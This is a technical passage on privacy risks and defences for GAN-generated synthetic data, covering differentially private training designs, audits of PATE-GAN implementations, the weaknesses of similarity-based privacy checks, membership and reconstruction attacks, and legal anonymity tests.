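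A photograph's high score could come partly from similar photographs in the training set, so the attack doesn't measure how much that one photograph contributed. Measuring one record's effect would require training the GAN many times with and without it, while keeping the preprocessing and the choice of the final version fixed. The leave-one-out tests of CTGAN by Stadler and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues didn't keep the preprocessing fixed.

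A failed attack is even harder to interpret. For the PGGAN trained on 20,000 faces, attacks reached an AUC of 0.54 using synthetic images, 0.68 using the generator's weights and 0.91 using the discriminator. The generator's weights evidently held information that the attack on synthetic images missed. The attack using the discriminator may have done better still because much of what the discriminator memorized never reached the generator, or because the attack on the generator's weights failed to find it.

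## Defences that limit what the feedback carries

The generator learns only from the discriminator's feedback, so a data holder can't protect people by cutting it off. Instead, the data holder can limit how much any one record changes the feedback and add enough random noise to hide a change of that size. Done correctly, this gives the generator a differential privacy guarantee. Other defences make the generator less likely to copy training records but give no guarantee.

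### Clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DPSGD). In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) apply it to the discriminator. Each update has four steps:

1. Put each real record into the batch with a small fixed probability, and add a batch of synthetic records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately. If it is longer than a limit $C$, shorten it to $C$ without changing its direction. This is clipping.
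3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the total.
4. Divide by the expected number of records and update the weights.

The table shows how much one real record changes the critic's weight $w$ in a single update of the toy GAN, with a batch of ten.

| Record | Change in $w$ without clipping | Change in $w$ with $C = 1$ |
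|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

With $\sigma = 1$, the noise in $w$ has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the biggest change any record can make. If an attacker sees this update and knows everything except the noise and whether the record at 50 took part, their best guess about whether it did is right about 69% of the time. Without clipping, the record would move $w$ by 50 standard deviations, and the attacker would almost never be wrong.

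When there are several weights, clipping shortens the whole gradient to length $C$ if it is longer than that. In the simple discriminator that outputs a probability, the gradient has length 25 for the outlier at 50 and 0.71 for the ordinary record at 1. Clipping with $C = 1$ reduces the outlier's gradient to length 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The outlier is still less protected than the ordinary record, because it contributes as much as the limit allows.

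The attacker's evidence also builds up across updates. If a record takes part in 100 updates and the attacker sees them all, noise with $\sigma = 1$ hides almost nothing. Bringing the attacker back to 69% takes $\sigma = 10$. In a batch of ten, noise that strong would hide what the records have in common, but in a batch of 1,000 it adds an error of only about 0.01 to the average gradient. Differential privacy therefore reduces quality less when there is a lot of data.

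Clipping also distorts what the generator learns. If nine records average 0 (all within the limit) and the tenth is at 50, the toy generator normally settles around 5. If the critic clips the real records' gradients at 1, the generator settles around 0.1. This helps protect the person at 50, but it makes the output less useful to a researcher who needs to know that a tenth of patients have enormous bills.

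### What the post-processing argument needs

If every discriminator update is differentially private, the generator has the same guarantee by the post-processing rule, because its updates use only the discriminator's weights and random latent vectors. The guarantee also covers any number of synthetic records. As in the theorem by Bousquet and colleagues, indirect access to the data is useful because the data holder has to add noise in only one place.

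The argument holds only if every use of the real data goes through a private step. Preprocessing is the easiest use to overlook. Software for tabular data often reads each column's range and categories from the raw data, and CTGAN's list of countries may have exposed the only person born in the Netherlands. Noise in the discriminator would not have removed that country from the list. A data holder can avoid this problem by fixing ranges and categories in advance, or can estimate them privately and include the privacy loss in the total. Choosing the best checkpoint by comparing it with real data is another use that needs a private step.

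The noise must also match the sensitivity, which is the largest change one record can make. Batch normalization, common in image networks, breaks this requirement because it rescales each record using the average and spread of the whole batch. One extreme record therefore changes the other records' gradients as well as its own, and clipping each gradient separately no longer limits that record's effect. Bie and colleagues removed batch normalization from their discriminator for this reason.

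The privacy loss then has to be added up over all updates. The usual formulas assume that each batch is a fresh random sample, so it is uncertain whether a given record was included. Software that shuffles the data once and works through it in order violates that assumption.

Finally, the guarantee protects individual records, so it is weaker for a person who has several, as with Alice's ten photographs. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network* by merging each patient's admissions into one list of diagnoses, so that each of the 46,520 patients had one record.

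### Noise in the discriminator's updates

"Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network" introduced DPGAN, a Wasserstein GAN that adds noise only to the critic's updates. The critic's weights are differentially private after every update, so the data holder can release both networks.

Xie and colleagues relied on weight clipping instead of gradient clipping. The original Wasserstein GAN already clips the critic's weights, and they argued that this limits the gradients too. It doesn't in the toy GAN, where the critic's score is $wx$, so a record's gradient for $w$ is $x$, however small $w$ is. Limiting the weights limits the gradients only if the records are limited too. The paper assumes they are, but its formula for the longest possible gradient leaves out the first layer, where the gradient is proportional to the record's own values and an extreme record has its most direct effect.

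A larger gap in the accounting is that the paper's formula for the noise covers only one round, in which the critic updates five times, while the training on handwritten digits ran for 500,000 rounds. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula gives noise of only 0.016 times the gradient limit. With batches of 64 from 60,000 images, a given image has about a 0.5% chance of entering one of the five batches in a round. If it does, its gradient can be about 60 times as large as the noise. The guarantee could fail with a probability of about 0.5% in a single round, whereas the stated $\delta$ is 0.001%. The same formula requires about 700 times as much noise when applied to all 2.5 million updates.

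Clipping each record's gradient and counting every update repairs both faults. *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model (Technical Report)* (2018) already clipped the gradient of each real record, and this became the usual design. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (March 2026) described DPGAN itself as clipping the discriminator's gradients. The name DPGAN now covers programs that limit a record's effect in different ways, so a data holder who wants the guarantee has to check the code.

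### Noisy votes on synthetic records

PATE-GAN, from 2019, puts a second discriminator between the real data and the generator. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) set out the procedure in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*:

1. Split the real data into separate parts and train one discriminator, called a teacher, on each part.
2. Let the generator produce synthetic records, and let every teacher vote "real" or "fake" on each of them.
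3. Add noise to the two vote counts and label the record with whichever count is higher.
4. Train another discriminator, the student, on the synthetic records and their noisy labels.
5. Train the generator on the student's feedback.

Each person's record reaches only one teacher, and each teacher has one vote, so removing even an extreme record can change at most one vote on each synthetic record. With 100 teachers and noise with a typical size of 10 votes, the noise overturns a majority of 70 to 30 for "real" 2.7% of the time. If removing a person's record makes the count 69 to 31, the rate rises to 3.2%. When the teachers split 50 to 50, changing one vote from "real" to "fake" lowers the chance of the label "real" from 50% to 45%.

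The student never trains on real records, and the labels it trains on are private. The data holder can therefore release the student and the generator, but not the teachers.

This design can fail because the student sees only what the generator produces, as Long, Wang and colleagues point out in *G-PATE*. If the teachers label nearly all of it "fake", the student learns little about what real data look like and can give the generator little useful feedback.

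### Noise in the slopes

GS-WGAN trains its discriminators on the real data without protection. It clips the gradients that they pass to the generator, then adds noise to the clipped gradients.

Clipping distorts gradients less in Chen and colleagues' method than in many private GANs. They measured an average gradient length of about 12 under a standard GAN loss, where a typical clipping limit would be 4. Their Wasserstein loss includes a gradient penalty that keeps gradient lengths close to 1, so clipping at 1 changes the gradients little.

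However, the noise must mask a larger change, because removing one record could alter the discriminator everywhere and, in the worst case, reverse its slope at every synthetic record. Two opposite slopes of length 1 differ by 2, so the sensitivity is 2 for each synthetic record. Doubling the number of synthetic records in a generator update therefore doubles the bound on that update's privacy loss, in the units Chen and colleagues use for accounting. To limit the total loss, they split the data into as many as 1,500 parts, each with its own discriminator, and used one discriminator at random for each step. With 1,000 parts, a person's record can affect about one step in a thousand.

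A formal privacy guarantee can still be too weak to protect individual records. Chen and colleagues report an $\varepsilon$ of about 599 for the federated version of GS-WGAN. This is roughly 10,000 times smaller than the value for the method they compared it with, but it puts no meaningful limit on what an attacker could learn.

G-PATE also protects the slopes, but has the teachers vote on them. For each synthetic record, every teacher calculates the direction the record should move. A random projection compresses this direction to a few numbers (ten for images), and each teacher votes for the range that each number falls into. After a noisy count of the votes, the generator receives the middle of the winning range for each number. An outlier can change one teacher's votes, but it can't push the result further by being more extreme.

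The projection is essential because every number needs its own private vote. Long and colleagues trained a classifier on synthetic handwritten digits generated with $\varepsilon = 1$ and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy was 11%, about the same as guessing, without the projection and 59% when the projection reduced each gradient to ten numbers.

The four designs differ in what the data holder may publish:

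| | Where the noise enters | Safe to release | Must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | The discriminator's updates | Both networks | Only the data |
| PATE-GAN | The teachers' votes on synthetic records | Generator and student | Teachers |
| GS-WGAN | The slopes sent to the generator | Generator | All discriminators |
| G-PATE | The teachers' votes on slopes | Generator | Teachers |

GS-WGAN's privacy guarantee does not cover the discriminator, as DPGAN's does, so an attacker who steals a GS-WGAN discriminator can attack it as *LOGAN* attacked ordinary ones.

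PATE-GAN and G-PATE count less privacy loss when the teachers agree, so the total, $\varepsilon$, depends on the real data, and publishing it can leak information. A bound that ignores the votes avoids this. With such a bound, G-PATE's accuracy on the digits at $\varepsilon = 1$ fell from 59% to 55%.

### The cost in quality

Bie and colleagues showed that much of DPGAN's poor image quality came from an imbalance in training. DPGAN adds noise to the discriminator's updates, which slows down the discriminator but not the generator. The generator then gets ahead of the feedback it depends on and starts to produce many versions of the same few images. For several years, researchers had blamed the poor images on the idea of adding noise to the discriminator's updates.

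The remedy was to update the discriminator more often for each generator update. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 10$, increasing the number from 1 to 50 cut FID from 205.3 to 18.5 and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic images from 40% to 93%. This did not weaken the privacy guarantee, because only discriminator updates use real data and both versions made 450,000 of them. The version with 50 updated the generator 9,000 times instead of 450,000. Going beyond 50 made the digits worse, while for pictures of clothing the best number was about 100.

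More training weakened the privacy guarantee and could also make the images worse. With ten discriminator updates per generator update, the digits were best after 50,000 discriminator updates, when $\varepsilon$ was about 2.85. By 150,000, many of the 6s and 7s were nearly identical.

The results improved again with larger batches and a discriminator that trained more when it fell behind. The rows for earlier work combine the best published figures, which may come from different studies.

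| | Digits, FID | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, FID | Clothing, accuracy | Faces, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN without privacy | 3.4 | 97.0% | 16.5 | 79.5% | 92.0% |
| Earlier DPGANs, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 179.2 | 80.1% | 243.8 | 61.0% | 54.1% |
| Other private GANs, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 61.3 | 80.9% | 131.3 | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| DPGAN by Bie and colleagues, $\varepsilon = 9.32$ | 12.8 | 95.1% | 62.3 | 74.7% | 82.4% |

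The face classifier only had to tell men from women, so the remaining gap of almost ten percentage points is large. Bie and colleagues also acknowledge that private diffusion models, which other researchers developed at the same time, did better than their GANs.

An $\varepsilon$ near 10 is a weak guarantee, and stronger guarantees reduce accuracy far more. In the comparison by Long and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 1$, accuracy on the digits was 59% for G-PATE, 42% for PATE-GAN, 40% for DPGAN and 14% for GS-WGAN. That ranking may change, since better tuning improved DPGAN so much at $\varepsilon = 10$.

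Rare groups tend to lose the most, because the noise that hides one unusual person can also hide what a few hundred unusual cases have in common. Ganev and colleagues tested six implementations of PATE-GAN with $\varepsilon = 1$ on a credit card dataset where only 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent. Fraud detectors trained on the synthetic data had an average AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 for four of the implementations and 0.74 for the best one, compared with 0.82 for detectors trained on real data.

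### What audits of PATE-GAN found

Stadler and colleagues had already traced a leak in the original PATE-GAN software to its preprocessing. Ganev and colleagues found much more extensive problems. They examined six public programs, three of them by some of PATE-GAN's inventors, and audited each with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 1.

An audit uses the membership game to estimate $\varepsilon$. The auditors train many generators with a chosen record and many without it, and an attacker tries to tell from the synthetic data which generators were trained on the record. Suppose the attacker's false-positive and false-negative rates are both at most 10%. Then the true-positive rate is at least nine times the false-positive rate, which requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so a program that claims an $\varepsilon$ of 1 does not meet its stated guarantee.

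The auditors used two datasets. One was an artificial worst case with four identical records of zeros and a target record of ones. The other held the records of 858 women screened for cervical cancer, and the target was a real patient. To choose her, they ran small trial attacks on 64 of the patients whose records were farthest from the others and picked the most exposed one. The attacker saw only synthetic data, never a network. In the artificial case, the attacker counted how often each possible record occurred in each synthetic dataset. In the attack on the patient, the attacker summarized each synthetic dataset by every column's average, extremes and spread. Both attacks used a classifier to decide from these numbers whether the target had been in the training data.

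On both datasets, all six programs leaked significantly more than $\varepsilon = 1$ allows. Even with an attacker who made no mistakes in 400 tests of each kind, the method could not have measured an $\varepsilon$ above about 4.7, so the true values may be higher.

Ganev and colleagues then read the code and listed 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. The main privacy faults were:

| Program | Faults |
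|---|---|
| Original (2019) | One discriminator reads all the data; nothing tracks the total $\varepsilon$; wrong noise formula; exact label shares and value ranges come from the raw data |
| Updated (2021) | All teachers read the same part of the data; wrong noise scale; ranges come from the raw data |
| Synthcity | Every teacher ends up reading all the data; total $\varepsilon$ far too low; ranges come from the raw data |
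| Alan Turing Institute | One discriminator reads all the data; nothing tracks the total $\varepsilon$; wrong noise formula |
| Borealis AI | Total $\varepsilon$ too high; ranges come from the raw data |
| SmartNoise | Total $\varepsilon$ too high |

Some of these mistakes are small coding errors that break the privacy guarantee. The original program used Python's `^` to raise a number to a power, but in Python `10 ^ 5` is 15, not 100,000. The updated program set the noise scale to a parameter instead of its reciprocal. The two are equal at the default value of 1, but at that value the program uses up its privacy budget within a few rounds. At 0.001, the value the auditors used, the noise was about a thousandth of a vote when it should have been about a thousand votes.

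Letting the teachers' data overlap is just as serious. If every teacher is trained on a patient's record, removing that record could change all 100 votes instead of one. The privacy loss from each label could then be 100 times the calculated amount.

The last two programs in the table also failed the audit, but their failures are harder to explain. They divide the data correctly, and overestimating $\varepsilon$ should make them stop training too early, which lowers quality but doesn't weaken privacy. Counting those two errors as privacy violations makes the total of 19 look slightly worse than it is. Ganev and colleagues suspect the cause is the privacy analysis in the original PATE-GAN paper, which differs by a factor of two from the earlier work it builds on and omits a condition that the earlier proof requires. If they are right, a program could follow the paper exactly and still lack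 the privacy guarantee.

PATE-GAN's published quality may also have depended on a leak. On average, the programs fell 25% to 77% short of the original paper's results. But when the auditors let the original program copy the exact share of each label from the training data, it fell only 3% short, and its average AUC on the credit card data rose from 0.50 to 0.88. Long and colleagues handled this step properly in G-PATE by estimating the label shares privately, using 0.01 of their total $\varepsilon$ of 1. However, their comparison on the credit card data used the published PATE-GAN figures, so it may have overstated PATE-GAN's performance.

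The auditors reported the faults in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although Synthcity and SmartNoise were each getting more than 4,500 downloads a month. Ordinary attack benchmarks can easily miss such faults. In the 2025 comparison by Ward and colleagues, PATE-GAN had the lowest average leakage of nine generators.

### Defences without a guarantee

Some researchers have tried to avoid the drawbacks of adding noise by training the GAN to resist membership inference directly. The evidence for these defences is that particular attacks failed, which is weaker than a correct bound on leakage, however many attacks were tried. A different attack might succeed, or the test might have been too coarse to detect the leak. For example, in a test with 200 members and 200 non-members, an attack that identifies ten members with certainty and guesses on everyone else has an expected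 accuracy of 51.25%. Pure guessing does at least that well in about a third of such tests.

In *privGAN*, Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2021) split the data into parts and train a separate generator and discriminator on each. An extra network is trained to identify which generator made a synthetic record, and the generators are trained to make it fail. If a generator copies records from its own part, its output is easy to identify and it is penalised, which pushes all the generators towards what the parts have in common.

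The defence was tested against three attacks: the discriminator attack from *LOGAN*, an idealized attack that makes optimal use of a discriminator's scores, and the Monte Carlo attack on generators. In the Monte Carlo test, the attacker was given two sets of records and had to pick the one made up of members, which is easier than deciding whether one person is a member. The table shows the accuracy of the *LOGAN* attack, for which guessing gives 10%.

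| | Ordinary GAN | Privacy weight 0.1 | Privacy weight 1 | Privacy weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 47% | 14% | 12% | 10% |
| Clothing | 53% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| Faces | 72% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 57% | 42% | 15% |

These are large improvements, but the penalty is an average, so rare copying hardly affects it. With two generators and a weight of 1, copying one patient's record in one of every thousand synthetic records adds at most 0.0007 to the generator's loss. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the leak grew with longer training, and they say privGAN offers no direct way to bound it.

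**MP-GAN.** *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN* (Ha, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) adds a membership attacker to the training loop. The attacker uses the discriminator's internal response to a record to predict whether the record came from the training data or from a small reference set. The generator and discriminator learn to make the responses to the two sets look alike.

The experiments used only 200 training and 20 reference images, which makes overfitting likely. One attack used the discriminator's score, another its internal response, and the third how closely the generator could reproduce an image. With a strong enough penalty, all three did no better than guessing. On the digits, the score attack was more than 70% accurate at the end of training against every other private GAN tested, including privGAN, which had reduced an attack to chance on thousands of digits.

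The comparison is unfair to the GANs with formal guarantees. GS-WGAN's discriminators are supposed to stay secret, so a successful attack on them doesn't violate its guarantee. DPGAN's guarantee covers its discriminator, but even an $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows an attack to be right up to 73% of the time.

Ha and colleagues also tried to show that MP-GAN doesn't learn details of individual records. They added a small white square to the training images but not to the reference images, and the square hardly ever appeared in the output. However, all the training images shared the square, so it was a feature of the whole set rather than of one record. Their reconstructions of faces are more relevant, because they lost glasses, wrinkles and bandanas but kept the general shape of the face.

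They acknowledge that their theory does not guarantee that records outside the training process will look the same as members. The reference records also need protection. These records are used only to train the built-in attacker, but the generator and discriminator learn from that attacker's outputs, so information about the reference records can reach the generator by another indirect route.

Memorization rejection discards synthetic records that are too close to a training record, so that the generator doesn't learn from them. This addresses copying, but a record can leak even if the generator never produces a near-copy of it. Counting near-copies afterwards therefore tests only whether the rejection worked.

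Rejecting synthetic records that are too close to training records can create a leak if the rule is applied strictly to a release. Suppose a hospital publishes 100 synthetic records for every training record, after deleting all those within a certain distance of any training record. If an attacker would normally expect ten synthetic records that close to a person's data and finds none, their absence suggests that the person was in the training set. Rejection during training may leave a weaker version of the same pattern.

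**Ordinary regularization.** Mukherjee and colleagues mention that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and the Wasserstein loss may also protect training records by reducing overfitting. Neither technique limits how much a single record can influence the model. BigGAN's discriminators overfitted despite regularization, and the attacks in *GAN-Leaks* succeeded against Wasserstein GANs trained on small datasets.

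## What a data holder can claim about GAN-made data

Data holders who publish a GAN's output usually have to say something about its privacy. They commonly make four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The records are artificial | A description of the process, showing that every released record came from the generator | Whether they leak anything |
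| No record is a copy | A comparison of every released record with the training data, using a stated definition of a copy | Leaks without a copy, such as one rare value |
| Known attacks failed | The attacks used, the attacker's access, the people targeted and the error rates | Better attacks, and people nobody tested |
| A differential privacy bound holds | A proof covering every use of the real data, code that matches the proof, and the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Whether $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and inferences from population facts |

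A differentially private generator may produce an exact copy of a patient's record by chance. The patient is still covered by the privacy guarantee, which limits how much training on the patient's data raised the probability of that copy. A release that contains no copies can still expose someone completely.

Calling a GAN-made dataset artificial offers little reassurance, because almost all of them are. People still treat the claim as decisive. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which argued that synthesis makes attacks "virtually impossible" because the original observations "are simply no longer there". The attacks on generators trained on a few hundred faces show that synthesis alone does not prevent attacks.

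### Similarity checks

Publishers usually support the claim about copies with a similarity check. They keep part of the real data out of training as a holdout set, then test whether the synthetic records are closer to the training records than the holdout records are. The holdout set shows how much resemblance to expect by coincidence. Yao and colleagues define the three usual checks:

- **Identical match share.** The synthetic data pass if they contain no more exact matches with training records than the holdout set does.
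- **Distance to closest record (DCR).** For each synthetic record, the publisher finds the distance to the closest training record. The data pass if the 5th percentile of these distances is at least as large as for the holdout set.
- **Nearest-neighbour distance ratio.** This check divides the distance to the closest training record by the distance to the second closest, and again compares 5th percentiles. A low ratio means that a record is close to one training record and far from all the others.

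Written out, the DCR check is

$$Q_{5\%}\Big(\min_{x \in \text{training}} d(s, x)\Big) \;\ge\; Q_{5\%}\Big(\min_{x \in \text{training}} d(h, x)\Big)$$

where $s$ runs over the synthetic records, $h$ over the holdout records, and $Q_{5\%}$ is the 5th percentile.

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, looked at twelve companies that sell synthetic data. All twelve used such checks or related filters, and five offered no differential privacy. Nearly all claimed to comply with privacy law. (Ganev worked at the time for Hazy, one of the twelve.)

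*Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that a percentile can't protect the most exposed person. Comparing with a holdout set also creates a loophole. Synthetic data that exactly copied the holdout set would pass all three checks, but publishing them would release half of the sensitive records.

### A dataset that passes and exposes a patient

Suppose a hospital trains a generator on four patients and holds out four others. The distance between two records is the number of columns in which they differ.

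| Record | Sex | Age | District | Smoker | Diagnosis | Distance to closest training record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | F | 40s | North | no | asthma | |
| Training 2 | M | 60s | South | yes | diabetes | |
| Training 3 | F | 60s | East | no | diabetes | |
| Training 4 (Carl) | M | 30s | West | no | Fabry disease | |
| Holdout 1 | F | 40s | North | yes | asthma | 1 |
| Holdout 2 | M | 60s | South | no | diabetes | 1 |
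| Holdout 3 | F | 60s | South | no | asthma | 2 |
| Holdout 4 | M | 40s | North | no | diabetes | 2 |
| Synthetic 1 | F | 40s | South | yes | asthma | 2 |
| Synthetic 2 | M | 60s | East | no | asthma | 2 |
| Synthetic 3 | F | 60s | North | yes | diabetes | 2 |
| Synthetic 4 | F | 60s | South | yes | Fabry disease | 2 |

With so few records, the smallest value can stand in for the 5th percentile. There are no exact matches. The synthetic records have a smallest distance of 2 and a smallest ratio of 0.67, compared with 1 and 0.25 for the holdout set. The synthetic data therefore pass all three checks.

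Suppose that Carl is the only person in the area with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and that the generator can't produce a diagnosis that was missing from its training data. The fourth synthetic record then proves that Carl's record was in the training data, although it differs from his in four of the five columns. The synthetic record's closest training record belongs to someone else, so removing Carl's record wouldn't change the measured distance.

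*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposed a different check, which counts how many synthetic records are closer to a training record than to a holdout record. Here the count is zero, so the data also pass this check. The paper warned that identical matches are neither necessary nor sufficient for a privacy leak.

A publisher could protect Carl by adding a rule against unique values. But a combination of common values can expose a person just as well, and a fixed rule covers only the kinds of leak its designer thought of.

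### How often leaky datasets pass

Carl's case is a small version of that of the Dutch-born person in the Adult dataset. Yao and colleagues found that such failures are common. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with CTGAN, BayNet and IndHist. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and real dataset, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. In the other two, at most 12% failed any check.

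The attacks still succeeded. In most combinations, the AUC was at least 0.6 for a significant share of the 100 outliers targeted, and at least 0.8 for some. In the combination where 12% of the datasets failed, the attack worked equally well when Yao and colleagues kept only the datasets that had passed. Changing the percentile didn't help. For BayNet on Adult, every dataset passed at every setting from 0 to 10%.

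They also trained two kinds of diffusion model on tables, ten of each. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR check. For most of them, an attacker with the model's weights identified more than 20% of members without wrongly flagging any of the 200 non-members. Random guessing would identify about 0.5% of members without flagging a non-member.

Yao and colleagues also conclude, on thinner evidence, that the average distance is useless as a continuous measure of privacy. For BayNet on Adult, they compared each target's exposure with the average distance in the datasets used to test that target. The training data for those datasets were almost the same for every target, so the average could hardly vary. The result shows that an average over a whole dataset can't identify who is exposed, but not whether it can help compare generators. For the diffusion models, they had only ten datasets of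 each kind, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### When the scores are the leak

Some vendors let customers run the checks on any synthetic dataset and see the scores. Computing the scores requires the real training data, so each score can reveal something about that data. Ganev and De Cristofaro built an attack called ReconSyn to exploit this. The attacker can query one trained generator and the checks, and can add or remove synthetic records before running the checks. The attacker has no reference data and doesn't know what kind of model the generator is.

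This access makes membership inference almost trivial. The attacker submits a synthetic dataset, adds the target's record and submits it again. If the number of exact matches rises, the target was in the training data. The attack was always right and took two queries and less than a second.

ReconSyn goes further and recovers records that the attacker doesn't know:

1. Generate a large synthetic sample and find its sparse regions, where outliers are likely to be.
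2. Generate more records in those regions and use the scores to find each one's distance to the closest training record. A distance of zero means the attacker has found a real record.
3. Take the near misses and change them one column at a time, keeping any change that reduces the distance, until they match.

The scores describe whole datasets, but an attacker can still learn about one record by padding the dataset with copies of another record whose distance is known. Suppose the attacker submits one candidate record with 100 copies of a common record known to be at distance 2. If the check reports an average distance of 1.98, the 101 distances add up to about 200, so the candidate's distance is about zero.

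The table shows the share of training outliers recovered from the three GANs, all trained without privacy noise. For the digits, the share includes recovered images with one wrong pixel.

| | Adult, after step 2 | Adult, after step 3 | Census, after step 2 | Census, after step 3 | Digits, after step 2 | Digits, after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGAN | 2% | 78% | 15% | 82% | 0% | 97% |
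| PATE-GAN | 2% | 81% | 37% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| CTGAN | 0% | 80% | 74% | 90% | 0% | 80% |

Across all the datasets and generators tested, including two that are not GANs, the attack recovered at least 78% of the outliers.

Ganev and De Cristofaro attribute this mainly to the scores, and three further tests support this explanation. The attack still recovered 95% of the outliers when they replaced the generator with a program that drew points from the true distribution without using the training data. On a reduced version of Adult, it recovered more than 95% even when the generators had differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It also recovered about 79% of all the training records when the generator was a program that filled each column with random values. The post-processing rule doesn't protect the scores, because computing them uses the real data again.

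The 78% is therefore very weak evidence of what a generator learns from the discriminator's feedback. It also depends on many queries, up to 5,000 rounds in the longest test. When the attacker had one synthetic dataset and one set of scores, the attack recovered 8–17% of outliers on the reduced Adult data, and at most a third of its guesses were right. On the other datasets it recovered none. The reduced Adult data allow only about 100,000 different records, which makes lucky guesses much more likely.

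A vendor could stop showing the scores, but customers would have to trust its claim that the data had passed. Adding privacy noise to the scores would use up some of the privacy budget with every new dataset. Limiting the number of queries is difficult when the software runs on the customer's own computers.

### Choosing an attack test

A publisher who claims that attacks failed should have tested attackers with access to everything it releases. If it releases a synthetic dataset and its similarity scores, the attackers should get both. They should also get reference data, since outsiders can often find similar records.

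One kind of test runs an attack on many people's records against a single trained generator and measures how many of the training members it finds. A leave-one-out test measures one person's exposure but takes far more training. Yao and colleagues used 1,000 generators to prepare each attack and another 1,000 to evaluate it. Every run must repeat the whole process, including preprocessing and checkpoint selection, or the test will miss leaks from those steps.

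The targets should include both outliers and people chosen at random.

The number of non-members tested limits which error rates the publisher can report. If an attack flags none of 200 non-members as members, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members with no false positives. A checkable claim might read: "With the synthetic data and 5,000 reference records, our strongest attack found 2% of 3,000 members at a 1% false-positive rate." Readers can't judge a statement that the data "resisted membership inference", because it omits the attacker's resources, the error rates and the number of records tested.

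### A cheaper test

Few publishers can afford thousands of training runs. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, reduce the number to two by changing the attacker's task:

1. Divide the real data into two groups of target records and, optionally, a set of shared records.
2. Train one generator on the first group plus the shared records, and another on the second group plus the shared records. Produce a synthetic dataset with each.
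3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, deliberately letting it overfit.
4. Use the classifier to guess which group each real target record came from.

If both generators learned only facts about the population, the classifier can do no better than chance on the real records. With 3,000 records, the publisher could divide them into the three sets of 1,000 and train each generator on 2,000. The usual attacks that use many training runs needed extra data 20 to 74 times the size of the training set.

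The researchers tested eleven generators on three datasets, repeating most tests four times, and counted a risk as detected if the AUC was above 0.5 every time. ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of the 33 cases, DOMIAS in 22, and a distance check in 3. The standard for detection is lenient, because the AUC for a generator that leaked nothing would be above 0.5 in all four repetitions about one time in 16.

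For CTGAN on Adult, ReMIA's AUC was 0.53, while an attack on the most isolated person, using 1,200 training runs, reached 0.59. Across all cases where the researchers ran both, the attack on the most isolated person scored 16 percentage points higher on average, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.17, which was not significant. ReMIA therefore tests average leakage and can't show that the most exposed person is safe. The study also doesn't report true-positive rates at low false-positive rates.

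Scassola and colleagues also say that the distance check does not reliably indicate risk. It did badly as a pass-or-fail test, since only BayNet and SynthPop scored above the 50% that signals a leak on Adult. But its raw scores put the eleven generators on Adult in almost the same order as ReMIA did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The researchers' comparisons hide this agreement because they treat all scores below 50% as 50%. The distance score may still be useful for comparing generators, although both measures may partly reflect how well each generator imitates the data.

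All three researchers work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data, and the company's own generator was among those tested. That generator's AUC on Adult was 0.60, higher than that of any GAN tested.

### A fixed dataset or an open generator

A test result applies only to the kind of release tested. Suppose one in every 10,000 records a generator produces exposes Carl. A fixed release of 1,000 synthetic records has about a 10% chance of containing such a record, while a customer who can request a million records will get about 100. Many products also let customers request a specific kind of record, such as those of patients with Fabry disease.

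Unlimited queries seem to matter less for the average person, since collecting far more synthetic faces in *GAN-Leaks* helped the attacker only a little. The extra danger comes mainly from rare outputs, which barely affect an average.

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue in their 2026 paper on anonymity claims that publishers should assess the generator and every dataset it could produce. That is clearly right when customers can query the generator. If the publisher has deleted it, a test that gives the attacker unlimited queries will overstate the risk. The publisher still has to test more than the released file, because that file is a single random draw and a second release would give attackers more information.

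With differential privacy, the distinction mostly disappears because only retraining or fine-tuning on the real data adds to the privacy loss. Similarity checks must use the real data again for each new dataset, and they don't track the total leakage.

### Official tests of anonymity

These distinctions have legal consequences. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose of removing identities from data as "legal rather than technical", because the law regulates data that identify a person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to data that are effectively anonymous, but it does apply to training a GAN on personal data, whether or not the output is anonymous.

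Ganev and De Cristofaro collected the main European and British tests. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires anonymization to reduce the risk of identification "to a sufficiently remote level". Data holders must consider the "means reasonably likely to be used" and imagine a motivated intruder who is competent and has appropriate resources. The ICO and an earlier EU working party name three risks:

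- **Singling out** means isolating one person's record.
- **Linkability** means connecting records or datasets in a way that identifies someone.
- **Inference** means deducing something about a person "with significant probability" from other facts.

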